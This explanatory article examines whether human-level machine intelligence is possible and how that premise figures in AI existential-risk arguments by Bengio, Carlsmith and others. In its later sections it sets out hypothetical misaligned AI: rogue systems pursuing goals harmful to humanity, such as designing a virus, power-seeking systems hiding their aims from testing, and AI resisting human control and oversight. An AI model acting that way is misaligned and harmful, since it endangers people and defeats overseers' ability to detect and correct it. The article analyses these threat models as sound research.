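# Expert agreement that machines can reach human-level intelligence, and its role in arguments about AI existential risk

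## What it means to say that human-level intelligence does not need biology

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Many arguments for taking this risk seriously start from the claim that human-level intelligence can exist on something other than a biological brain. This claim, the possibility premise, is older than the worry about risk, and people who use it often add that experts accept it. In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* of a "general consensus" on it in the scientific community. Whether there is such a consensus, and how much it would matter, depends on exactly what the experts would be agreeing to.

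AI research began with a version of the premise. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely that a machine could simulate them. They did not claim to have shown this, and the words "in principle" leave open whether anyone will ever find the description. They thought the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw a larger obstacle in the fact that nobody could write programs that made full use of those machines. They also hoped for a significant advance within the summer, a forecast that a person could have thought absurd while sharing the conjecture.

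### The same process in different materials

A substrate is the physical material in which a process runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. Substrate independence is the thesis that a process depends on its pattern of causes and effects, whatever material carries it. For example, a person can sort a row of numbered cards by comparing each neighboring pair from left to right, swapping the two if the larger comes first, and repeating this until a pass needs no swaps. If the cards read 3, 1, 2, the first comparison gives 1, 3, 2, the next gives 1, 2, 3, and a second pass changes nothing. A chip that holds the three numbers as patterns of voltage can make the same comparisons and swaps in the same order and end with the same row.

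Many things do not survive a change of material. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "causal topology" for the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. He calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Digestion is not an organizational invariant, because if the parts of a digestive system are replaced one by one with pieces of metal that keep the same causal pattern, the system will eventually stop extracting energy from food. Flying is not one either, since an airplane can keep its causal topology while standing on the ground.

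Chalmers grants that most properties, like digestion, depend on what a system is made of, but argues that most mental properties do not. On this view, belief, learning and perception are defined by what causes them and what they cause. A system with the same causal pattern will therefore have the same mental states, except for those that also depend on the surroundings, such as knowledge. Chalmers gives the same answer to the objection that a computer model of a mind would not be a mind, just as a model of a hurricane is not a hurricane. A hurricane must contain moving air, but sorting requires no particular material, so a simulated sort really does put the numbers in order. Much of the dispute over the possibility premise is about whether intelligence depends on a particular material, as digestion does, or only on the causal pattern, as sorting does.

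*Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* also raises an objection from physics: every real process needs energy, which the card example ignores. Energy certainly affects whether a machine is practical, but it seems to count against possibility in principle only if the non-biological version would need more than anyone could ever supply.

### Universal machines and the Church–Turing thesis

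The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the reason for thinking that a single machine could follow any set of rules. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the digital computer by comparing it with a human computer, in the older sense of a clerk who calculates. The clerk follows fixed rules from a book, may not depart from them, and has an unlimited supply of paper. The machine has a store in place of the book and the paper, an executive unit that performs single operations, and a control that makes sure the instructions are followed in the right order.

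A digital computer can work out the behavior of any other machine that moves in distinct steps from one definite state to the next, provided its store holds a table of which state follows from each state and input. Turing called digital computers universal because, with enough storage and speed and the right program, any of them can do the work of any other. He pointed out that this includes even Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that used wheels and cards and no electricity. He therefore considered it only a superficial likeness that brains and modern computers both run on electrical signals. The universal Turing machine is an idealized digital computer with an endless tape as its store.

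The Church–Turing thesis does not by itself show that a computer can do whatever a brain can, though people often cite it in support of that claim. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church arrived at the thesis independently in the mid-1930s. It states that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls a method effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives its result in a finite number of steps, demands no insight, and could be carried out by a person with paper and pencil. Applying the thesis to brains requires the further assumption that an effective method can reproduce what brains do.

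The philosopher John Searle left out that step in 1992, when he argued that a digital computer could simulate the brain's operations and that this followed trivially from Church's thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church's and Turing's arguments do not support any such conclusion. The mistake is common enough to have a name, the Church-Turing fallacy. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to a printed encyclopedia describes being astonished to find it in their own entry on artificial intelligence.

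The inference depends on the physical claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as desired. This is an open question. Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and still behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate with unlimited accuracy. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible.

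The claim looks safer for brains than for nature as a whole. Chalmers argues that the known low-level laws of physics appear to be computable, and that biological systems are too noisy for thought to depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity. A digital model might not do exactly what a particular brain did, but it would do something that brain could have done if the noise had been slightly different. Turing had made much the same point about the differential analyser, a calculating machine whose quantities vary smoothly. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for pi, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 and so on with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that thought is computation, and Chalmers accepts that the computational view would be false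 if uncomputable physics were at work in the brain.

Even if brains exploit some process that no digital computer can simulate, the possibility premise could still be true, because engineers might build a non-biological device that exploits the same process. Not every non-biological machine is a digital computer. The differential analyser, for example, was not. Conversely, Turing's clerk was a living thing doing a digital computer's work. Turing would have liked to allow every kind of engineering technique in his test, but he saw that this might let in a person reared from a single skin cell, which few would call building a thinking machine. He therefore allowed only digital computers. This restriction suited his purpose, but an expert who doubts that digital computers can think may still accept that other machines could.

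### Performance and experience

In most arguments about AI risk, intelligence means what a system can get done. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of expert opinion from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as one that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The definition does not mention consciousness. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a small program that solves calculus problems better than most people do. Few would suppose that this narrow but capable program feels anything.

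Intelligence and consciousness get mixed up partly because philosophers often state substrate independence as a thesis about consciousness. Bostrom (2003), for example, writes that a system with the right computational structures and processes can have conscious experiences, whether it runs on neurons or on silicon. Chalmers also defends this stronger thesis. He supposes that a brain and a silicon copy with the same causal topology have different experiences. If the brain were turned into the copy a few neurons at a time, then at some point replacing a small part, less than a tenth of the whole, would have to change the experience. Both versions of that part could then be installed side by side, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change an experience of red into one of blue, say, but the system could not notice or report the change because its causal pattern would stay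 the same, which Chalmers considers absurd.

Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical hardware. *What we are is more than what we do (2021)* argues from this theory that computers may soon replicate any human capacity without being conscious, whatever software they run. Under the theory, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as people are. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations on the neuron-replacement thought experiment against some of the theory's advocates, and would rather wait until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious. Both positions are compatible with human-level AI being possible.

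Computational functionalism is the view that mental capacities consist in computations, which suitable hardware of any kind could carry out. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? (2025)* points out that a person can hold this view and still deny that AI on today's standard types of processor can be conscious. A person can also reject it and think that some digital systems could be conscious, provided their hardware meets conditions that are not strictly computational. The risk arguments don't require settling most of this, because a machine that outperforms people at planning or at breaking into computer networks would be just as capable if it had no experiences.

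### Five claims

Arguments about AI risk tend to run together five claims:

1. Human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle.
2. People can build it.
3. Today's methods will get there.
4. It will come soon.
5. It would be dangerous.

People who agree that a machine could do the brain's work may still disagree about whether, how and when anyone will build one, and whether it would be dangerous. Some may doubt that people will ever understand the brain well enough to build such a machine. Others may expect success but think it will take an idea nobody has had yet. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several answers, 32.5% of respondents chose methods that were "currently completely unknown". Others may trust today's methods but expect the necessary chips and electricity to take decades. Those who expect such machines within five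 years may also expect people to keep them under control. Bengio reported a consensus on the possibility premise but "profound disagreements among AI scientists" about a dangerous loss of control.

Only some of the claims in the list imply the ones before them. Whatever people can build is possible, and anyone who thinks that today's methods will produce human-level AI must also think that people can build it. But someone can consistently expect human-level AI soon and think that today's methods will never produce it, because a new method could arrive quickly. Danger does not depend on the date either, since a machine built in three hundred years could be as harmful as one built next year.

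People can be much more confident that conscious machines are possible than that they will exist soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 73% that one will ever be created, 50% that one will be created by 2050, and 20% that one will be created by 2030. These estimates are about consciousness, so they do not measure belief in human-level performance. Such performance may well arrive earlier, since 89% of participants thought digital minds unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

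### What would count as a consensus

Turing thought it absurd to settle what "think" means by a Gallup poll. A poll also cannot settle whether the possibility premise is true, but it can show whether experts believe it if we know who the experts are, what they were asked and how many agreed.

Müller and Bostrom are unusually open about whom they surveyed. They invited the participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and in two conferences on AGI, the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% among the AGI participants, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence, 29% among the most-cited authors, and 10% among the Greek researchers. As a result, the AGI participants were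 a fifth of those invited but over two fifths of those who replied. If "experts" means leading technical researchers, only the 29 replies from the most-cited authors are relevant.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of existing, and let them answer "never". They did not ask whether HLMI is possible in principle. Still, a respondent who named a year for 50% must think there is at least an even chance that it is possible. Those who answered "never" may think HLMI is impossible, or may only think it is beyond human skill. Another question, about whether HLMI's effect on humanity would be good or bad, told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so the answers to it are not evidence about whether HLMI is possible.

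No fixed percentage turns agreement into consensus, but the figure should at least be a share of people, and survey reports often give something else. The 90% in Caviola and Saad is a median probability, which means that half of the participants put the possibility of digital minds at 90% or higher and half at 90% or lower, not that nine in ten experts agreed. Caviola and Saad do report a share of people when they say that only 12% of participants thought the eventual creation of digital minds less likely than not, but they warn that believers in digital minds are probably overrepresented in the group.

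## Yoshua Bengio's 2023 argument, which starts from the consensus

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. For years he saw little danger of AI escaping human control. When the journalist Will Knight asked him about it in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), Bengio answered that researchers did not build AI that way, and that their systems learned slowly from millions of examples and improved only at specialized tasks. His objection was about the methods of the time, and he could have held it while believing that human-level machines were possible. In May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which starts from the premise that such machines are possible and argues that people could build an AI capable of causing a catastrophe.

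### The steps of the argument

Bengio calls an AI system "potentially rogue" if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. He argues in five steps that people could build one:

- Hypothesis 1: human-level intelligence is possible, because brains are biological machines.
- Hypothesis 2: a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally become more intelligent than people, because of its technical advantages.
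- Claim 1: given both hypotheses, people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans across the board) that sets and pursues its own goals.
- Claim 2: such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
- Claim 3: given both hypotheses, people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence.

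The technical advantages in Hypothesis 2 come from digital hardware. An AI system can run on many computers at once, and the copies can pool what each has learned. It can read far more than any person, because brains take in and give out information slowly. It can also use far more power. Bengio estimates that a human brain uses about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors, of the kind that trained the language models of 2023, uses about a million watts. He grants that evolution gave brains some built-in aids to learning that AI systems still lacked.

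For Claim 1, Bengio relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Researchers had already used it to train systems that pursue goals, so he expects they could give goals to a superintelligent system too. To illustrate Claim 2, he imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm. He raises as a possibility that the AI would design a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle to fixing the climate. He then describes how someone might come to build such a system. For example, a few people might want to destroy humanity, or competing armies and companies might give their AI systems more and more autonomy.

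Without Hypothesis 1, Claims 1 and 3 lose their support, because Bengio gives no other reason to think that people could build a superintelligent AI. Hypothesis 2 and Claim 2 could still be true, since they only describe what certain machines would be like if they existed. Even without Hypothesis 1, AI could still be dangerous. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio points out that an AI would not have to be better than people at everything to cause a catastrophe, since even a virus could destroy humanity.

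### From brains to computers

Bengio derives the "general consensus" on Hypothesis 1 from an agreement among biologists that human brains are complex machines. He reasons that if people could work out the principles that make their own intelligence possible, they should be able to build AI systems that are at least as intelligent. He cites no survey to support the consensus.

Biologists agree that human brains are biological machines. This shows that at least one kind of machine can have human-level intelligence, but the only known examples consist of living cells. Stomachs are biological machines too, and a computer can simulate digestion without digesting anything. To get from brains to computers, Bengio therefore needs the further assumption that intelligence is more like sorting, which a computer can actually do. A biologist can call the brain a machine without having a view on this assumption.

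He also moves from what is possible to what people can build. His reasoning depends on people first working out the principles of intelligence. But when he turns to the digital advantages, he restates Hypothesis 1 as the claim that we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning. That is a claim about current human knowledge, and a month later, in the FAQ, he agreed that AI researchers were still missing fundamental pieces. Claim 3 keeps the condition that people know the principles, yet a few lines later Bengio writes that knowing the recipe for a rogue AI is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 gives no reason to expect that anyone will find the recipe, and neither would even a perfect consensus that human-level machines are possible.

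### Must a skeptic believe in the supernatural?

According to Bengio, anyone who rejects Hypothesis 1 must either believe that intelligence has some supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism. He calls functionalism the basic hypothesis behind computer science, which makes both options sound implausible. But computer science does not depend on any theory of the mind. A sorting program or a universal Turing machine works whether or not thinking is computation.

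People can reject computational functionalism for purely physical reasons. Penrose, for example, holds that thought depends on uncomputable physics. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), lists things in the brain that may not be computations in Turing's sense, including continuously varying electromagnetic fields, chemicals that diffuse freely between neurons, and exact timing. Timing matters because a brain that ran at the wrong speed might not work at all, whereas a computation depends only on the order of its steps and stays the same whether each one takes a microsecond or a year. Seth adds that digital computers can simulate many such processes, though usually only approximately. An approximation may be enough for a machine that only has to perform well.

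Other skeptics can accept computational functionalism, believe in nothing supernatural, and still doubt that people will ever build human-level AI. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that creating it by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the computing resources required grow too fast for anyone to supply. The principles of intelligence may also be too complicated for human engineers to discover. People who hold these views can accept Hypothesis 1, because they doubt that people can build human-level AI, not that it is possible. They would still reject Claims 1 and 3.

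A further problem is that Bengio defines computational functionalism as the hypothesis that our intelligence "and even our consciousness" come down to causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the hardware. Someone who thinks that a computer could outdo every human at every task but could never feel anything would reject this hypothesis, yet fully accept that human-level machine intelligence is possible. Many writers, including Seth, use the term for a view about consciousness alone, so a rejection of "computational functionalism" in the literature often has no bearing on Hypothesis 1.

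None of Bengio's three claims depends on consciousness, and later in the post he treats it as an extra that some researchers would like to give their creations. As Seth notes, Turing had already separated consciousness from intelligence in 1950. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think that anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines could think.

### Capable machines without minds

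Searle and Seth are the best-known examples of people who reject computational functionalism without appealing to anything supernatural. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person uses the rules to match the characters by shape and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their form, and that alone cannot give them a meaning.

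In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle concluded that no program can by itself produce intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something, and that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain. He accepted that a machine could think, because "we are precisely such machines". In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (1990), he again distinguished whether a machine can think from whether it can think just by running a program. Searle therefore accepts the premise that Bengio takes from the biologists, but denies that the right computations are enough for a mind.

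Searle's argument assumes that the room answers well, since nobody would be tempted to say that anything in it understood Chinese if the answers were poor. Hildt (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains his term "strong AI" as the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, while "weak AI" only simulates thought. The term can mislead here because it doesn't describe how capable a machine is. A weak AI in this sense could be as capable as Bengio's argument requires.

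Seth's position, biological naturalism, is that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He does not think life has to be carbon-based, and he rules out any appeal to a special life force. He told Nautilus that he has an "incredibly complicated biological machine" inside his head. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if engineers make AI more like a brain or a living thing. Seth sees intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, so in his view a machine could in principle be intelligent without being conscious.

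Some of Seth's readers think his view leaves even more room for machines than this. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats biological naturalism as a kind of functionalism based on what organisms do rather than on computation, because a different material might in principle have the same causal powers.

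Biological naturalism would threaten Hypothesis 1 if people needed consciousness for some of the things they do. Seth thinks intelligence and consciousness are plausibly independent as far as logic and the laws of nature go, but that consciousness might in practice be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. Recent AI systems are evidence against intelligence depending very broadly on consciousness. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes computational functionalism as the dominant view of recent decades, now shaken by systems that reproduce human abilities and arguably pass the Turing test without being conscious. People who reason this way treat the success of machines as a reason to doubt functionalism about consciousness, but that success also supports Hypothesis 1.

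### What philosophers and AI researchers answered

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey gives some idea of how widely philosophers accept the views Bengio relies on. The survey was sent to 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. On the nature of the mind, 52% accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical, and 32% accepted or leaned toward non-physicalism.

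Roughly 1,000 philosophers answered each of the more specialized questions. The organizers assigned each of these questions to a random sixth of the participants, and most of the other answers came from people who volunteered for extra questions. On consciousness, functionalism was the most popular of the five theories listed, with 33% accepting or leaning toward it, followed by dualism at 22%. Computational functionalism is only one form of functionalism, so its share is probably smaller. 67% said that Searle's Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and 18% said that it does. 39% accepted or leaned toward counting some future AI systems as conscious, while 27% rejected this. Only 3% counted any AI system of 2020 as conscious.

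These figures show that philosophers have no consensus on computational functionalism as Bengio defines it, with consciousness included. They are much weaker evidence about whether philosophers think a machine could match human performance, because nobody asked them about that. Someone who thinks the Chinese room understands nothing may still expect machines to speak perfect Chinese. Non-physicalists can also accept Hypothesis 1. Chalmers, one of the best known, argues that a silicon copy of a brain would have the same mind.

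AI researchers are closer to the "scientific community" that Bengio had in mind. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences or journals in 2022. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, but it did not mention consciousness, so interest in that topic should not have affected who replied.

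About half of the researchers estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. Their median answers were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how likely it was that no AI system would ever have subjective experience. The median answer was 10%, but at least a quarter of the researchers said 50% or more, and these high answers pulled the mean up to 29%. So most AI researchers lean toward expecting conscious machines at some point, but there is far more dissent than the word "consensus" suggests. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, researchers who expect it never to happen don't necessarily think it is impossible.

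Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Around 280 researchers and 420 members of the US public answered for each task. The table gives the share who thought each task required subjective experience.

| Task | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
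| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Chat convincingly online | 21% | 31% |
| Run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

For each task on the list, most of the researchers thought a machine could do it without subjective experience. The tasks that matter most for a takeover, such as making money and winning political support, were among those that the fewest researchers said required experience. A researcher can think a task doesn't require experience without predicting that AI will master it. Still, these answers are better evidence for Hypothesis 1 than any forecast of conscious machines, because they show that most AI researchers would not consider a lack of consciousness a barrier to human-level performance.

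### Doing the same work in a different way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid most of these difficulties by assuming less. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. In its online supplement, they answer the question *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* Like Bengio, they think that brains are enormously complicated machines and that the parts nobody understands do not run on magic. But they do not rest their case on this or appeal to expert agreement.

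Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if some part of human reasoning were very hard to reproduce in a machine, AI could do the same kind of work by other means. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997. They focus on whether machines become able to predict and steer the world, whatever else those machines may lack, including consciousness.

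This premise is weaker than Bengio's, and so easier to defend. Someone can agree with Searle about understanding, with Seth about consciousness, and even with Penrose about the physics of the brain, and still think that machines could do the work. The premise also makes human ignorance of the brain less of an obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and developers who grow a system don't have to know how it will solve a problem.

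But Deep Blue shows only that a machine can play chess in a different way, not that there is another way to do everything needed to overpower humanity, such as running a research program or deceiving a government. That has to be shown for each ability, and the best evidence is what AI systems can do. The premise also doesn't rebut the view that the work itself is intractable, because a problem that is too hard for every method is too hard for a machine that works differently from a brain.

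### The missing step about defense

Someone can accept both of Bengio's hypotheses and all three of his claims and still not expect a catastrophe. Bengio shows at most that people could build a rogue AI smarter than any human. By the time anyone does, other people may have AI systems of similar ability to help defend them. To justify expecting a catastrophe, Bengio also needs a reason to think these defenses would fail.

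He could supply one in several ways. Perhaps nobody will be able to align a superhuman AI, meaning make it reliably pursue what people intend, and so no trustworthy AI will be available to help with defense. Perhaps destroying is much easier than protecting, so that a moderately superhuman AI could cause a disaster that only a far more capable one could prevent. Careful developers might hold back while reckless ones do not. Or AI might improve so quickly that hardly any new defenses exist when the first rogue system appears. Each of these is a substantial claim, and the fact that brains are machines does not support any of them.

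In the FAQ, Bengio makes the step about defense explicit. He invites experts to estimate the probabilities of four statements, assuming that regulation and society do not change in relevant ways:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will intentionally tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
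- D: given A and either B or C, existing defenses will protect us.

He then approximates the risk of catastrophe as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

If B and C are independent, the middle factor is the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose someone answers 50% for A, 20% for B, 50% for C and 80% for D. The middle factor is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6%. If the same person had only 20% confidence in existing defenses, the risk would be 24%.

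Hypothesis 1 has no term of its own in this formula. People who think human-level AI is impossible will put A at or near zero, but so will people who think it is possible but a century away. Bengio still defends the hypothesis in the FAQ, in more careful words. He now claims a scientific consensus only that brains are biological machines, and adds separately that he sees "no evidence of inherent impossibility" in a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence. The second claim is easier to defend than a claim that there is general agreement that such machines are possible. In his summary of the main reasons for concern, he cites experts on timing instead, saying that many of them think superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years.

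In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Bengio listed four factors that governments could influence: the ability to cause harm "in spite of society's defenses", access to powerful AI, misalignment, and the raw intellectual power of the systems. He also gave a different reason for believing that machines can be intelligent. Since the 1980s, he had worked on the hypothesis that a few scientific principles explain intelligence, much as the principles of physics explain the physical world, and he found the progress of deep learning compelling evidence for it. This is better support than the biologists' view of the brain, because it comes from machines that people have built, but it is open to dispute in a way that the biologists' view is not. Bengio said that he and Yann LeCun thought researchers were still missing aspects of reasoning,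 while Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with them, believed that the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

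## How much the premise contributes: Carlsmith's estimate and the analysis of survival stories

Most arguments about AI taking over would fail without the possibility premise, the claim that machines can match human abilities. The premise is far from sufficient, because these arguments also depend on claims about what people will build, how those machines will behave and whether anyone will stop them. Bengio's formula has no separate term for the premise, but two other works divide the argument into steps with a probability for each, so we can calculate how much the premise contributes.

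Some worries about AI do not depend on the premise, since a machine could cause a catastrophe without being better than people at everything, as Bengio noted in his FAQ. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a similar argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

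Carlsmith's argument has six premises. He estimated the probability of each assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six numbers gives the probability that all of them are true. The last column of the table, which is not in his report, gives the product if someone were certain of that row's premise and kept his other five numbers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product if this premise were certain |
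|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
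| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |
| All six | 5.1% | |

Carlsmith based the 65% for premise 1 on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' investigations and on expert opinion. He invited readers to substitute their own numbers. On premise 2, he counted people as having an incentive to build APS systems if these were the best way to get something they wanted, even if they would prefer something safer. Likewise, people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if they can't make any other kind. He doubted premise 2 mainly because collections of specialized systems might do the work without planning or strategic awareness.

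He found premise 3 much harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a capable system that would never seek power. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. Testing might also expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they hid their aims.

On premise 4, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give some warning, but he also expected the least careful developers to press ahead and put pressure on the rest to follow. The trillion dollars of damage that premise requires is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought damage on that scale was still very far from the loss of all human power, so he put premise 5 at 40%. He had thought little about premise 6, but considered it very likely that an unintended and permanent loss of power would ruin humanity's prospects.

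Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### What certainty about the premise would add

Carlsmith's first premise is that people will be able to build APS systems, and afford to, by 2070. This is a much stronger claim than that human-level machines are possible in principle, though it is weaker in one respect, because an APS system need only outperform people at some important tasks. Carlsmith thought it very likely that artificial systems could in principle reason and learn much better than humans, so his 35% doubt about the premise seems to be mostly about timing.

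If everyone became certain that premise 1 was true, the product would rise from about 5% to about 8%, and if everyone became certain it was false, the product would fall to zero. Agreement that human-level machines are possible in principle would have a smaller effect. Suppose someone shares all of Carlsmith's numbers, and 10 points of their 35% doubt about premise 1 come from thinking that such machines may be impossible. Their chance of the machines being built by 2070, if they are possible, must then be 65/90, or about 72%. Convincing this person that the machines are possible would raise their product from 5.1% to 5.7%.

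Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. Greater confidence in premise 1 cannot fully explain the increase, because even complete certainty about it would have raised the product of his probabilities only to 7.9%.

Carlsmith and Nate Soares also disagree mostly about premises other than whether people can build APS systems. Carlsmith's appendix shortens the argument to three premises: people can affordably build APS systems by 2070 (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. If both had been certain of the first premise, Carlsmith's product would have been 7% and Soares's 90%.

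Agreement on the possibility premise therefore removes one reason for dismissing the risk, but it tells us little about how large the risk is. Carlsmith and Soares both accepted the premise, yet their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about seventeen.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse Carlsmith's question of what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. They count both near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices as destruction, but not a future in which AI governs and leaves people a good deal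 of personal freedom. They consider the next few thousand years.

If humanity survives, one of the two premises must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways in which each could fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
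- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

The possibility premise bears directly only on the technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues' doubts about the other three survival stories concern politics, motives and safety engineering. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though each developer would gain by breaking it and everyone would share the danger. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade governments to agree to a ban, but none of the accidents they mention has held back a technology for anywhere near that long.

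AI systems count as aligned in their sense if they have no reason to destroy people, even if they don't love humanity. Perhaps they only care about obscure mathematics. But such systems would still need energy and materials that people also want, and they might resist human control. If the systems left Earth without harming anyone, companies would go back to developing ones they could use.

Oversight has to work for a very long time against systems that keep improving, and every safety measure can fail. Even small risks add up. If the chance of destruction were only 0.1% a year, it would reach 63% over a thousand years. AI could help improve oversight, but Cappelen and colleagues expect that new capabilities would sometimes outpace the protections against them.

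### A plateau without impossibility

A technical plateau would certainly follow if extremely powerful AI were impossible. Cappelen and colleagues consider the objection that superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence is a bundle of different abilities with no common scale on which one system could be far above another. They cite Bostrom's answer that a being could have ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. They also reply that the threat may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level AI systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the possibility premise, which is about human-level intelligence.

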